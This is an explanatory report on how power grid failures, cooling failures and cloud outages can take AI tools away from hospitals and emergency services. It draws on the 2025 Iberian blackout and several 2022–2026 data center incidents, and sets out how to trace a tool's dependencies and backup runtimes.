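# Grid Failures and the Resilience of AI in Hospitals, Emergency Response and Grid Control

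## How power grids fail and how AI depends on them

An electric grid is the system of power plants, high-voltage transmission lines and local distribution wires that supplies electricity to homes, businesses and public services. Hospitals, emergency call centers and grid operators now use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of their work. AI software drafts doctors' notes, warns that a patient is getting worse, transcribes and translates emergency calls, and forecasts how much electricity a region will use the next day. These tools need electricity where people use them, and many also need it at a data center, a building full of servers that may be several states away.

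A power failure can therefore take AI tools away from nurses and dispatchers when their work is hardest. AI can also help cause a failure, because a large data center draws as much power as a city and can deepen a shortage or disturb the grid by switching off suddenly. Engineers also use AI to prevent failures by forecasting demand and spotting trouble early. All three roles affect how far hospitals and dispatchers can count on AI in a blackout, and whether grid reliability rules should treat AI differently from other uses of electricity.

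### Balance, frequency and voltage

The *Reliability Primer* (2024) from the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) compares each large grid to a single machine. North America has four of these grids, called interconnections: one for the eastern two-thirds of the continent, one for the West, one for Québec and one for most of Texas. Only a few small direct-current ties link them. Within each, customers use electricity the instant generators produce it, so supply must match demand at every moment, even though batteries and pumped-storage reservoirs can save energy for later. Engineers call both the demand and the customers behind it "load".

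A grid's frequency shows whether supply matches demand. Most power plants make electricity by spinning heavy rotors, and all the rotors in an interconnection turn in step. Their speed sets the frequency of the alternating current, which is 60 cycles per second (hertz) in North America and 50 in Europe. If customers draw more power than the turbines deliver, the difference comes out of the rotors' kinetic energy, so the rotors slow and frequency drops across the whole interconnection. The rotors' mass gives them inertia, a resistance to changes in speed, which slows the drop and allows a few seconds to respond.

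Operators schedule power plants hour by hour, let automatic controls correct the output in between, and hold reserves, which are generating capacity beyond expected demand that they can call on at short notice. If frequency still falls too far, relays automatically cut off blocks of customers. This is a form of load shedding, which means cutting off customers on purpose so that demand does not exceed supply. Generators also have protective relays, which disconnect, or "trip", them when frequency or voltage leaves the range the equipment can withstand. Each trip can make the original problem worse.

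Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current through a wire, is a local matter. It differs from place to place, and operators have to keep it close to its target everywhere, usually within 10 percent. They do so mainly by managing something called reactive power, which the power engineer Janusz Bialek explains for lay readers in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2026). Coils and capacitors store energy and give it back twice in every cycle of the current. This energy does no useful work, but it moves the voltage: coils, which by convention "consume" reactive power, pull voltage down, and capacitors, which "produce" it, push voltage up. The flow of reactive power Q along a line is roughly

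Q ≈ V₂(V₁ − V₂) / X

where V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at the sending and receiving ends and X is the line's reactance, which grows with its length. For a given permissible difference in voltage, a line twice as long delivers half as much reactive power. Operators thus cannot fix a voltage problem in one region with equipment in another.

A transmission line acts as both a capacitor and a coil. It produces reactive power in proportion to the square of its voltage, which hardly changes, and consumes it in proportion to the square of its current, which changes a lot. Voltage therefore falls when a line is heavily loaded and rises when it is lightly loaded. To limit the rise, some operators switch lines off at night so that the remaining ones carry more current. The largest European blackout in two decades resulted from the same physics.

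### Who runs and regulates the US grid

In much of the United States, regional grid operators balance supply and load, using wholesale markets to choose the cheapest set of plants that can do so reliably (FERC, *2024 Energy Primer*). PJM does this for 13 eastern states and Washington, DC, including the data centers of Northern Virginia, and ERCOT does it for most of Texas. Elsewhere, utilities balance the grid themselves. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit, writes the reliability standards for the high-voltage grid and enforces them with the help of six regional entities. FERC, which also regulates interstate transmission, must approve each standard before it takes effect. The standards were voluntary until Congress made them mandatory in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, after the August 2003 blackout. There were more than 80 by 2023, and fines can exceed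 $1 million per violation per day, according to FERC's *Reliability Explainer*. State utility commissions oversee local power lines, such as those outside a hospital, and state or local bodies usually decide how much generation is enough.

### Storm damage to local lines

Blackouts in the United States usually come from damage to wires near the customer. Customers went without power for an average of 11 hours in 2024, nearly twice the annual average of the previous decade. Hurricanes and other major events accounted for 80 percent of that time, according to the US Energy Information Administration's (EIA) *Hurricanes in 2024 led to the most hours without power* (2025). Hurricane Beryl cut power to about 2.6 million customers in Texas in July, and Hurricane Helene to about 5.9 million across ten states in September, according to T&D World's *U.S. Power Outages Nearly Double in 2024, Driven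 by Major Weather Events* (2025). Ordinary mishaps, such as a tree limb falling on a line, added about two hours to the average, much the same as in other years.

These averages include customers who never lost power, so they are a poor guide to how long a service must be able to run without the grid. In the worst-hit places, power can stay off for days or weeks because crews have to clear roads and rebuild lines one by one. Forecasters can see a hurricane coming days ahead, but nobody can predict whether a particular clinic will lose power. A hospital may lose power while the transmission grid and the data center it relies on, perhaps two states away, keep working. A storm at the data center can also cut off an AI tool at a hospital the storm never reached.

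### Shortages and the alert levels

In a power shortage, the wires are intact, but a heat wave or deep cold drives up demand while some power plants fail or run short of fuel. Operators usually see the gap hours or days ahead, and in North America they announce it through NERC's three-level Energy Emergency Alerts (EEA).

At level 1, the operator is using all its available generation and doubts that it can keep its required reserves. It stops interruptible sales to outside buyers, and customers notice no change.

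At level 2 the operator can no longer meet expected demand by ordinary means and starts to reduce it. Under its *Operating Procedures* (2022), MISO, the grid operator for a band of states between Minnesota and Louisiana, activates demand management programs, in which customers have agreed to use less power when asked. It also draws on contingency reserves, buys emergency energy, appeals to the public to save power and prepares to cut customers off. Ordering or paying a particular customer to use less power for a time is called curtailment, and a large data center is an obvious candidate.

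Level 3 means that load shedding is under way or imminent. MISO's procedure is then to cut "firm" load, the customers to whom it owes uninterrupted service, through rolling outages in a defined area. Each neighborhood is supposed to lose power for about an hour before the outage moves to the next, but the rotation can break down, as it did in Texas during Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, when many homes had no power for days.

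The alerts give managers at hospitals and call centers time to test generators, top up fuel, call in extra staff and decide which software to do without. But they may not get a warning at every level. Under NERC's rules, the reliability coordinator that oversees a grid operator can declare level 3 without first declaring levels 1 and 2, and if a large plant fails on an evening when supply is tight, managers may have only minutes to act.

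### Sudden collapse: Spain and Portugal, April 28, 2025

Some disturbances give no useful warning. At 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, convened a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators, which published its final report on the blackout in March 2026. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives a full account of the report.

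The day was mild and sunny, and Spain was exporting about 5 gigawatts. Wind and solar plants supplied about 70 percent of Spanish generation, much of it from the southwest. Only ten conventional power stations were assigned to control voltage, fewer than usual, and few of those were in the southwest. Spanish rules, unlike Portugal's, did not require renewable plants to respond to changes in voltage. These plants ran at a fixed power factor, absorbing reactive power in proportion to their output, so when their output fell, they did less to hold the voltage down.

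From 12:03 to 12:08, power and voltage in Iberia oscillated at 0.63 hertz, which the panel traced to the electronic converters of generation in southern Spain. A slower, more familiar oscillation followed from 12:19 to 12:22, with Iberian generators swinging against those in eastern Europe. Following standard procedure, operators reconnected ten transmission lines, reduced exports to France and switched off some reactors, which are large coils that lower the voltage. The oscillations died down. But power now spread over more lines and less of it crossed the country, so each line carried less current and, as Bialek explains, voltage rose. It was still within limits at 12:32.

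| Time | What happened | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduced output; small wind and solar units dropped off; net demand on local networks rose by about 317 MW | About 500 MW and 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada tripped on overvoltage and took wind and solar plants with it | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz tripped | 727 MW |
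| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces tripped | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe; automatic load shedding started | Cascade across both countries |
| 12:33:20–12:33:21 | The lines to Morocco, then the alternating-current lines to France, disconnected | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, still exporting, disconnected; the system collapsed | All remaining |

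When a plant disconnected from the grid, it stopped absorbing reactive power, and the lines around it carried less load. Both effects raised the voltage at the remaining plants, causing more of them to trip. By 12:33:18 Spain had lost more than 2.5 GW of generation, equal to about a tenth of its load, while no generator had tripped in Portugal. After that, the cascade moved too fast for any of the grid's defenses to stop it.

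Some plants disconnected too early. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that when the Granada transformer tripped, the voltage on its high-voltage side was 417.9 kilovolts (kV), well under the 435 kV that Spain allowed and within the stricter range of 380 to 420 kV used elsewhere in Europe. The panel found that the owners of some plants had set their protection to act below the required thresholds. Spain also had unused shunt reactors, which lower voltage. About 58 percent of their capacity was in use at 12:32, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), but staff had to switch the rest on by hand and did not have time.

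Load shedding worked as designed but could not stop the Iberian collapse. It was designed for a shortage of generation, which makes frequency fall. Here the underlying problem was high voltage, and disconnecting customers removed yet more equipment that absorbed reactive power. Bialek notes that this made the overvoltage worse, although the investigators concluded that blocking load shedding would not have saved the system. According to the panel's simulations, more spinning mass would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the rest of Europe either.

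Spain lost 25,638 MW of load and Portugal 5,900 MW, which was all the load in both countries, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Trains stopped, traffic lights went out and telecommunications failed across much of the peninsula. To restart a dead grid, engineers need power from a neighbor or from a "black-start" plant, which can start without outside electricity. They then connect generators and customers in small steps, keeping supply and demand matched. Spain began with power from France and Morocco. Several attempts to restart regions from local plants failed, and those regions had to wait for power from their neighbors. Portugal restored its grid at 12:22 a.m., about 12 hours after the collapse, and Spain at about 4 a.m., after nearly 16 hours. Many customers got power back sooner.

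People have argued since about whether renewable energy was to blame. The panel named no single cause and found some support for both sides. Solar plants dropped out first, but they were running in the fixed mode that the rules prescribed. Several large conventional plants that were supposed to control voltage met their target less than 75 percent of the time, and Spanish rules imposed no financial penalty for that. Bialek thinks Spain added renewables faster than it adapted its grid operations, which seems the fairest reading of the evidence. The Spanish competition authority opened proceedings against the grid operator and the big power companies in April 2026, and Bialek had no outcome to report as of August.

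When data centers disconnect a large load from the grid all at once, the lines carry less power and voltage rises, as it did after load shedding in Spain. Frequency rises too. This can happen when a brief fault elsewhere makes the data centers' protective equipment switch them to their own batteries, as it has in Northern Virginia. Engineers call the ability to stay connected through such a disturbance "ride-through".

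### What an AI tool needs

Any AI tool depends on power on site, a network, a computer that runs the model, and incoming data. The table shows these dependencies for a hospital tool that warns of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), a call center's live translation service, and a control room's solar power forecast. Arrangements vary by site.

| | Hospital: sepsis warning | Emergency call center: live translation | Grid control room: solar forecast |
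|---|---|---|---|
| Power on site | Outlets for monitors and workstations on the ward | The dispatcher's console and phone equipment | Operators' displays and desks |
| Network | Ward Wi-Fi and the hospital's internet connection | The phone network and a link to the translation company | Private lines to substations and an internet link to the forecaster |
| Computer that runs the model | A server in the building or a vendor's data center | Usually a distant data center | The operator's own servers or the forecaster's |
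| Incoming data | Vital signs and laboratory results | The caller's voice and location | Weather forecasts and readings from solar plants |

The computer in the third row only has to perform inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Training, or building the model, is separate work that may happen somewhere else months earlier.

Two kinds of equipment usually provide backup power on site. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) is a set of batteries that takes over immediately when the grid fails and powers the equipment for some minutes. A backup generator, usually a diesel engine, starts within seconds or minutes and runs for as long as its fuel and moving parts last. A site needs both for its computers, because a server that loses power for even a second shuts down and may take many minutes to restart, even if the generator starts quickly. Data centers and telephone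 companies use the same combination at very different scales.

A tool that depends on four things is less reliable than a tool that depends on only one of them. If each of the four works 99.9 percent of the time and they fail independently, all four work together 0.999⁴, or about 99.6 percent, of the time, which leaves about 35 hours a year without the tool. A backup helps a great deal when failures are independent. Two internet links that each fail one hour in a thousand would fail together one hour in a million. But if both links run through one street cabinet with one battery, a blackout disables both, and the chance of losing them together rises back toward one in a thousand. Engineers call this common-cause failure, in which one event disables several parts that were meant to back each other up. Extreme weather and grid collapse are the clearest examples because they can affect the building,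 the network and the sensors at the same time.

Before an outage, a service that uses AI must therefore know its fallback, meaning how staff will work without the AI, and how soon they will need it. That time depends on which of the four dependencies fails first. A hospital may store enough diesel for four days, but if the equipment that carries its data has batteries for only four hours, a tool that runs in a distant data center will stop after four hours, even though the hospital still has power.

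## Tracing what an AI service runs on and how long it lasts without the grid

To know when an AI tool will stop in a blackout, the people responsible for it have to write down everything it depends on and how long each part runs without grid power. This usually takes an electrician, a network engineer and someone who uses the tool every day, because few people know all the parts. The work starts with a list of the tools.

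### Listing the tools

Much AI arrives as a feature of another product. An update adds a sepsis score to a records system, or a phone supplier adds transcription, and nobody signs a contract that mentions AI. Asking staff on each shift which alerts, drafts and forecasts they act on will turn up tools that purchasing records miss.

For each tool, the list should record the decision it informs, how long the service can manage without the tool, and where the model runs. The entries below are for an imaginary hospital, and a real hospital's entries will differ.

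| Tool | Decision it feeds | Hospital can do without it for | Where the model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis warning | Whether to call a doctor to a ward patient | 1 hour | Server in the building |
| Translation app | Whether a patient has understood a question or a consent form | 15 minutes | Cloud |
| Portable ultrasound guidance | Where to hold the probe | 1 hour | On the device |
| Note drafting | What goes into the record | 1 day | Cloud |
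| Bed forecast | How many nurses to call in tomorrow | 2 days | Cloud |

The people who make the decision should fill in the third column with the worst hour of a storm in mind. The answer depends on what the tool replaced and whether that is still available. A hospital that still pays for telephone interpreters can go without its translation app for longer than one that has let the contract lapse.

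The links that matter depend on where the model runs, as listed in the fourth column. A model on a handheld device works until the battery runs down, and after that from any outlet with generator power. A model hosted on site also needs the server room, its cooling and the ward network. A cloud model needs the ward network, the line out of the building, the carrier's equipment and a distant data center.

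A tool that runs on site may still depend on an outside service, such as a login or license check. On November 12, 2026, a software bug took down Microsoft 365 for nearly 24 hours in 74 countries and territories, according to *Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026). Users lost e-mail, the Copilot assistant and Intune, which many organizations use to manage staff laptops and phones. The surest way to find such dependencies is to disconnect the internet for an hour on a quiet day and see what still works.

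It also helps to record how staff will find out that a tool has stopped. A sepsis warning system that receives no data may show no warnings, and a busy nurse could take that to mean that no patient has signs of sepsis.

### How long each link lasts

US fire and electrical codes require a hospital's generators to power the circuits that protect life and critical care within 10 seconds of an outage. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, expects them to plan for 96 hours without outside help. A hospital can meet that expectation with less than 96 hours of diesel if it plans to close units or move patients out, so its generator runtime should be calculated by dividing the fuel in the tank by the rate at which the generators burn it. A 10,000-gallon tank lasts 100 hours if the generators burn 100 gallons an hour. If a heat wave raises that to 140 gallons, the tank lasts about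 71 hours.

Generators do not feed every outlet, so for each on-site tool an engineer has to trace the circuits that power the server, the network switches between it and the ward, and the server room's air conditioning. The air conditioning is easy to overlook because the servers start normally without it and overheat only later.

*How power outages impact telecom networks* (The Star, 2025) reports that many mobile towers have batteries that last a few hours. After Hurricane Katrina, the US Federal Communications Commission adopted a rule in 2007 that would have required eight hours of backup power at cell sites, but it never took effect. California regulators later ordered wireless companies to keep service going for 72 hours during outages in areas at high risk of wildfire. In most other places, a hospital has to ask its carrier how long backup power lasts, and this may vary by tower.

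The glass in a fiber line needs no electricity, but the equipment at both ends does, and so do the amplifiers on long routes. In the Iberian blackout, access networks without batteries went off immediately, according to Beck Peccoz's (2025) talk to European network operators, *Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery*.

The Uptime Institute, an industry body that certifies data centers, requires enough on-site fuel for 12 hours at design load for every rating. Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) point out in *SPARC* that Spain's grid took 16 hours to return, so a Spanish data center with only the required fuel and no deliveries would have shut down four hours before power returned. In four of the eight officially investigated grid failures they compiled, some customers were without power for more than 12 hours. Many data centers store more than the minimum, and a vendor should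 be able to say how much.

Vendors and hospitals often count on refueling. Beck Peccoz reports that during the Iberian blackout, gas stations were shut and traffic jams blocked the roads, so tanker trucks could not refill. The list should therefore give how long each link can run without any delivery.

Once the times are on paper, the calculation is short. Take a hospital with fuel for 96 hours, a cloud site with 48 and a mobile tower with 4. The tool needs all three, so it lasts as long as the shortest:

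T = min(96, 48, 4) = 4 hours

More diesel at the hospital would not add a minute. A second route out of the building would. If the hospital adds a fiber line whose equipment can run for 24 hours, the tool needs only one of the two routes, and the longer-lasting one counts:

T = min(96, 48, max(4, 24)) = 24 hours

Moving the model to a server in the hospital would raise the figure to 96 hours, provided the server room and its cooling are on generator circuits. The hospital would then have to maintain the server.

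How long the tool lasts also depends on which links lose power. If a hurricane spares the data center but cuts power to the tower, the tower's 4 hours of backup power still matter, but the data center's 48 hours do not. If a storm cuts power only to the data center, the tool lasts 48 hours. It is worth repeating the calculation for a local storm, a failure at the data center and a collapse of the whole grid.

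### Mobile and internet service in the Iberian blackout

The 2025 blackout tested these figures in two countries. In Spain, the share of mobile users without service jumped within 30 minutes, as small antennas with little or no battery power went off. After two hours, about 12 percent of users on the worst-hit operator had no service, according to an analysis by the measurement company Ookla published by the GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body.

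Portugal's four operators fared very differently. In *From Vulnerability to Resilience* (2025), Luke Kehoe of Ookla used background scans from phones, which record whether a phone can reach any network, and found that more than a third of the country's users had no service at the worst point, on the evening of April 28.

| Operator | Peak share of users with no service | Course of the outage |
|---|---|---|
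| DIGI | More than 90% | Collapsed within four hours; service crippled for more than a day |
| Vodafone | Almost 70% | Rose in steps as batteries ran out, peaking about eight hours in; under 5% by midnight |
| NOS | Nearly 30% | Peaked early and stayed there until power returned |
| MEO | Just over 16% | Lowest peak and a short tail |

Kehoe credits MEO's result to large batteries at many sites. DIGI's network was new and concentrated in cities, where rooftops have little room for batteries. Its long outage suggests that central equipment in Lisbon failed as well. A coverage map would not have shown a hospital either the battery capacity or the dependence on central equipment.

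The scans count only users with no signal, so they understate the disruption to a tool that needs data. When homes lost power, they also lost Wi-Fi, and people moved to the mobile networks all at once. Operators were meanwhile switching off 5G to save their batteries and giving priority to calls and texts. Beck Peccoz estimates about two hours of service for mobile data and about four for calls. A tower with a four-hour battery may therefore support a cloud AI tool for only two hours, and the 4 hours in the example above could be too high.

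A SIM card from a second operator is a less reliable backup than it seems. Vodafone and NOS share equipment in rural and interior Portugal, so a clinic there with a card from each could have been relying on one tower.

The core of the internet did much better. Hohlfeld's *When the Lights Went Out* reports measurements at four large internet exchanges, where networks hand traffic to one another. Traffic fell by 33 to 70 percent within minutes as millions of users went offline, then settled at about its usual overnight level. The routers and data centers kept running. Hours later, the diesel generators at one major data center began to fail, and the loss of power in parts of that building disturbed routing around the world more than the blackout itself had.

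Spanish hospitals ran on their generators during the blackout, and El País reported no impact on the hospitals, according to Carbon Brief's *What we do – and do not – know about the blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025). A hospital with a working generator and an intact fiber line could probably still have reached an AI model hosted in Frankfurt, for example. The connection was most vulnerable between the hospital and the carrier's nearest building with backup power.

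### Why two generators are worth less than they seem

Hospitals and data centers install spare generators because any one generator may fail to start. If each of two generators fails to start 1 percent of the time, and the failures are independent, both fail 0.01 percent of the time (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001).

Now suppose a tenth of all failures are common-cause failures, from contaminated fuel, a flooded basement or the same mistake in maintenance. Engineers call this fraction beta. With p for the chance that one generator fails, the chance of losing both is roughly

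βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.0011

or about 0.11 percent, eleven times the figure for independent machines. Nearly all of it comes from the first term, which no extra generator can reduce. A third machine with the same shared weakness would bring the figure down only to 0.10 percent. Cutting the shared fraction from a tenth to a hundredth would bring it down to 0.02 percent with the two machines already there.

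Few sites could measure their own beta, because generators seldom fail and double failures are even rarer. The 10 percent here is an assumption. The formula is most useful for deciding where to spend money. Separate fuel tanks, rooms and control systems usually protect backup power better than another engine of the same make in the same basement.

### A cloud zone in London, October 2026

Google's London region shows how a few lines of control logic can be a shared cause of failure. The region has three zones, each meant to keep working if another fails. One of them, europe-west2-b, normally has two independent power feeds, backup generators and two redundant controllers that start the generators. *Google Cloud: Steuerungsfehler legte Cloud-Zone lahm* (Neiss, 2026) summarizes Google's incident report.

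After a load test on October 14, staff had to take feed B out of service for repairs, so they opened a circuit breaker and ran everything from feed A. On October 20 an underground cable outside the building failed and feed A lost power. The generators should have started, but both controllers still measured voltage on feed B, on the far side of the open breaker, where it could not reach the servers. Both ran the same logic, which did not check the breaker's position, so neither detected the outage or sent the start signal. The UPS batteries ran out at 7:00 a.m.

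Google had power back at 8:20 a.m., after 80 minutes, but the service outage lasted six hours and eight minutes. Many storage systems had to repair themselves after the abrupt shutdown, and Google held back the services that relied on them. Storage was ready at 11:13 a.m., and 99.5 percent of virtual machines were running by 1:08 p.m.

The list should therefore include how long each tool takes to recover. Suppose a data center runs out of fuel 12 hours into a 16-hour blackout and, once grid power returns, takes as long to recover as the London zone did. It would be back at about hour 21, so its customers would lose nearly nine hours of service because of a four-hour gap in fuel.

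Google Cloud's *Multiple services are experiencing issues in the europe-west2 region* (2026) listed 38 affected products. They included databases, storage, networking, the machines that run customers' own software, and Speech-to-Text, which turns recordings into text and might be used by a transcription tool. At 9:35 a.m. London time the notice still listed no workaround. By 10:24 Google was suggesting that customers move their work to another zone or region if they could.

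Customers who had planned for losing a zone also had problems. Neiss reports that the extra work overloaded parts of the two remaining zones, and some requests failed because they needed directory services in the failed zone. The zones had separate power but shared spare capacity and some software.

Revolut, a digital bank, reported trouble with card payments and cash withdrawals, according to KSL's *Google Cloud outage in UK eases after impacting digital banks*. The evidence on health care is weaker. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists hospitals among the affected organizations but names none. KSL's story, from Reuters, reports only that users had flagged problems with the National Health Service (NHS) in England on an outage-tracking site and that the NHS did not immediately comment.

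### Two hospital data centers in the heat of July 2022

A hospital that keeps its computers on site avoids the cloud's problems but takes on others. Guy's and St Thomas', a public hospital trust in London, lost most of its clinical IT on July 19, 2022, because its cooling failed, even though the grid did not. The trust's review, Guy's and St Thomas' (2023), gives the sequence almost minute by minute.

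The trust ran 371 IT systems from two data centers, one at Guy's Hospital and one at St Thomas', less than two miles apart. Each was the live backup for the other. London reached 40°C that day, as forecasters had warned.

Staff had planned to hose down the outdoor cooling units at St Thomas', which had poor airflow and had tripped in hot weather before. They made no such plan for Guy's, which had no trouble at 38°C in 2019. The air conditioning at Guy's began to trip at 12:18 p.m., and by 2:16 p.m. the room, normally at 20°C, had reached 50.3°C. Staff there lost time looking for a water supply near the rooftop units, and a broken hose connector delayed staff at St Thomas'.

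The room at St Thomas' peaked at 36.2°C, which was within the equipment's limits, but its main storage system began to fail at 2:22 p.m. The trust suspects a combination of old disks, heat and very dry air, but could not separate their effects. The system kept its data in groups of 20 to 22 disks and could rebuild a group that had lost two, which protects well against disks that wear out at random. But these disks were old and in the same hot room, and more of them failed during the rebuilding.

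The plan for a failure at Guy's was to move its systems to St Thomas', but by the time staff needed to do so, St Thomas' was failing too. The remote monitoring for the St Thomas' data center ran on the storage system that was breaking down, and so did servers that the staff Wi-Fi needed. Some of the recovery instructions were on a damaged server.

Both rooms were back to normal temperatures by 5:20 p.m. Electronic prescribing came back on July 29, and the trust did not close the incident until September 21. An AI tool that read patients' records or laboratory results would have lost access to them, as the doctors did, wherever its model ran.

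The trust found one case of moderate harm, in which a patient could not have a transplant when donor organs became available, though a later transplant succeeded. It also found 20 cases of low harm, all short delays or minor errors with medication or transcription. A medical examiner flagged two deaths for further review, and investigators found no connection to the outage. The harm review was still open when the trust published these figures in January 2023.

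The count is reassuring but has limits. During the worst two weeks, the trust carried out only 68 percent of its usual diagnostic tests and 71 percent of its planned surgical admissions, and received 64 percent of its usual referrals. Harm from a late diagnosis could take longer to appear than the review had been running. The low count also reflects exhausting work on paper by staff who had little warning.

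Most of the weaknesses were known. A contractor had recommended moving the St Thomas' cooling units in 2018, and a request for £195,000 to replace the air conditioning at Guy's was awaiting approval. The IT department had closed its risk register entry on overheating in 2020 and merged it with others. The trust's auditors found no entry for extreme heat or loss of air conditioning in the top-level risk registers of the other NHS organizations they checked. It was also foreseeable that the same weather would affect both backup sites, which were less than two miles apart.

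Large cloud companies also lose cooling. In May 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lost power in part of its Northern Virginia region after equipment overheated, and some services were still impaired the next morning, according to CRN's *AWS Confirms Data Center Outage Caused By ‘Thermal Event’*. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase went offline. Amazon did not immediately explain why the cooling could not keep up, according to The Next Web's *AWS was hit by overheating in northern Virginia*. A Google zone in the Netherlands was out for 14 hours and 55 minutes after power and cooling failed at one site, the Russian trade outlet ServerNews reported in *Зона недоступности* (2026).

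### Choosing a second route or a second site

A second link can back up a weak one, but it is hard to buy one that is really separate. Shreedhar and colleagues mapped 552 buildings that house 275 internet exchanges across much of Europe, and matched each building to the nearest high-voltage substations. The matches are estimates because utilities generally do not publish which substation feeds which building. In the Netherlands, where network operators do publish this, the correct substation was among the three candidates for 58 of 61 buildings.

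They found that fewer than half the buildings host more than one exchange, but those buildings hold 79 percent of the exchanges' sites. Two networks that look independent to a customer can meet in one building and rely on one set of generators. Knocking out the most-shared 16 percent of the substations that feed these buildings would cut power to half of the exchanges' sites.

The researchers also simulated a spreading failure. Losing the 5 percent of substations most central to the grid cut power directly to only 0.1 percent of exchange sites. Once the grid broke into islands, between 9 and 52 percent of the sites lost power, depending on how many islands could keep themselves running. To see where traffic would go, the researchers withdrew routes from sites on a live test network. Most traffic moved to the nearest remaining sites, which in Europe often depend on the same grid. When four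 metropolitan areas failed together, 7 to 40 percent of the addresses monitored in each were first rerouted to another of the four.

Floods can have the same effect. The number of networks reachable through the exchange in Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil, fell by 53 percent on May 3, 2024, and had not recovered three weeks later, according to *Analyzing the Effect of an Extreme Weather Event on Telecommunications* (2025). The exchange had connection points in several locations, but the flood covered a wide area.

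A backup site should be far enough away to have different weather and, if possible, a different grid. For a hospital in Georgia whose main cloud site is in Virginia, a second site in Texas or Oregon is a better backup than another in Virginia, because Georgia and Virginia are both on the Eastern Interconnection. The hospital also needs to ask whether the vendor has reserved capacity at the backup site, since everyone else in the failed region will want to move at the same time.

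### Cloud failures with the power on

An AI tool can go offline even when the weather is calm and every generator is full of fuel. *云服务中断成因正在发生变化* (2026), from the Chinese trade outlet CBINEWS, reports that the Uptime Institute's annual analysis still ranks power as the leading cause of major data center outages, with IT and network problems causing 23 percent of them in 2024. Haranas attributes the biggest cloud incidents of 2026 mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling. Both can be true because a power failure usually stops one building, while a bad update can stop a company's service everywhere.

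Microsoft's November outage spread that way. Kerravala reports that the bug had been in the company's network servers since July, and that the safeguards meant to contain a regional problem did not work. Haranas found that the affected customers included police departments, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell AI models to others. A hospital that has never bought anything from Microsoft may still use a product that depends on it.

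AI models are another shared point of failure. Haranas's list for 2026 includes several outages of Anthropic's Claude in August and one of Google's Gemini. If a hospital's note-drafting tool and its translation app come from different vendors but both send their requests to the same company's model, one outage stops both. The list of tools should name that company for each product, next to the cloud region.

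### Testing the answers

Vendors' figures and engineers' drawings can be wrong, so someone has to test them. Google ran a load test six days before its London zone failed, and the repairs after the test put the switches in the one position the control logic didn't cover. A generator test with everything in its normal position would not have caught the fault, so engineers should also test while one feed is out for maintenance, with extra staff on hand.

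After the heat failure, Guy's and St Thomas' recommended that staff rehearse emergency measures for all critical equipment, including equipment that has never caused problems. A ten-minute rehearsal on the roof would have revealed the missing water supply. A hospital can test an AI tool in a similar way by cutting its connection on a quiet weekday and timing how long staff take to notice, then how long the tool takes to work properly again after reconnection. The hospital should list both times beside the hours of fuel, and repeat the test whenever the vendor moves the model or the hospital changes its carrier.

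## Running a hospital when its AI stops

Once a hospital knows when each AI tool will stop, its staff need another way to do the work. This is easy for some tools, such as note-drafting software, because a doctor can type the notes instead, which is slow but familiar. It is harder for software that monitors patients, because a nurse may keep relying on it after it has stopped.

### What hospitals use AI for

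The most common clinical AI runs inside the electronic record, where it is easy to overlook. It uses each patient's vital signs and laboratory results to estimate the risk of sepsis or sudden deterioration, and pages a nurse when the risk passes a threshold. In 2024, 71 percent of US hospitals had predictive AI in their record systems, and about nine in ten of those used it to estimate risks for inpatients. The share with predictive AI was 37 percent among independent hospitals and 86 percent among those in a larger system.

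Imaging triage software checks scans as they leave the machine and moves urgent ones, such as those showing a suspected brain hemorrhage, up the radiologist's list. The American Medical Association's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* reports a 2026 survey in which 17 percent of physicians used AI to assist with diagnosis, the category closest to imaging triage. Thirty percent used it for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 19 percent used it to draft replies to patients' messages.

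Ambient AI tools listen to conversations between doctors and patients and draft the notes. By June 2025, 62.6 percent of the 2,784 US hospitals that use Epic, the country's largest record system, had adopted one, according to *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026). That figure includes hospitals whose parent system had adopted a tool or was still installing one, so fewer probably used it every day. Three products (DAX Copilot, Abridge and ThinkAndor) made up more than 80 percent of installations. An outage at one of these companies could therefore affect hundreds of hospitals that still have power.

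These figures go out of date quickly. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that 31.5 percent of hospitals had generative AI, the kind that writes text, in their records in 2024, and another 24.7 percent planned to add it within a year. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* cites a market research firm's poll of executives at 120 health systems, which found that 75 percent of the systems used at least one AI application in 2026, up from 59 percent a year earlier.

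### How the tools fail

| What happens | What staff see | How to notice it sooner |
|---|---|---|
| The tool is off | An error message or blank panel, but nothing at all if the tool only sends pages | Send a test alert at fixed times and sound an alarm if it does not arrive |
| The tool runs on old or missing data | Normal-looking scores that have stopped changing | Show the time of the latest reading beside every score |
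| The tool comes back after a gap | A burst of old alerts, or scores that ignore the missing hours | Announce the restart and compare the first scores with the patients |

Staff notice quickly when a note-taker or translation app is off, because they were about to use it. A failed alert tool is harder to notice, because a ward can go hours without an alert even when the tool is working. Suppose a ward normally gets four sepsis alerts a day at random times. It expects one every six hours, but the chance of getting none in that time is e⁻¹, or 37 percent, so the nurses have no reason to find a quiet night odd. A hospital with 20 such wards expects about 3.3 alerts an hour, and the chance of getting none in any given two hours is only about 1 in 800. Someone who sees alerts for the whole hospital, such as a night supervisor or an IT operator, is therefore best placed to notice that they have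 stopped.

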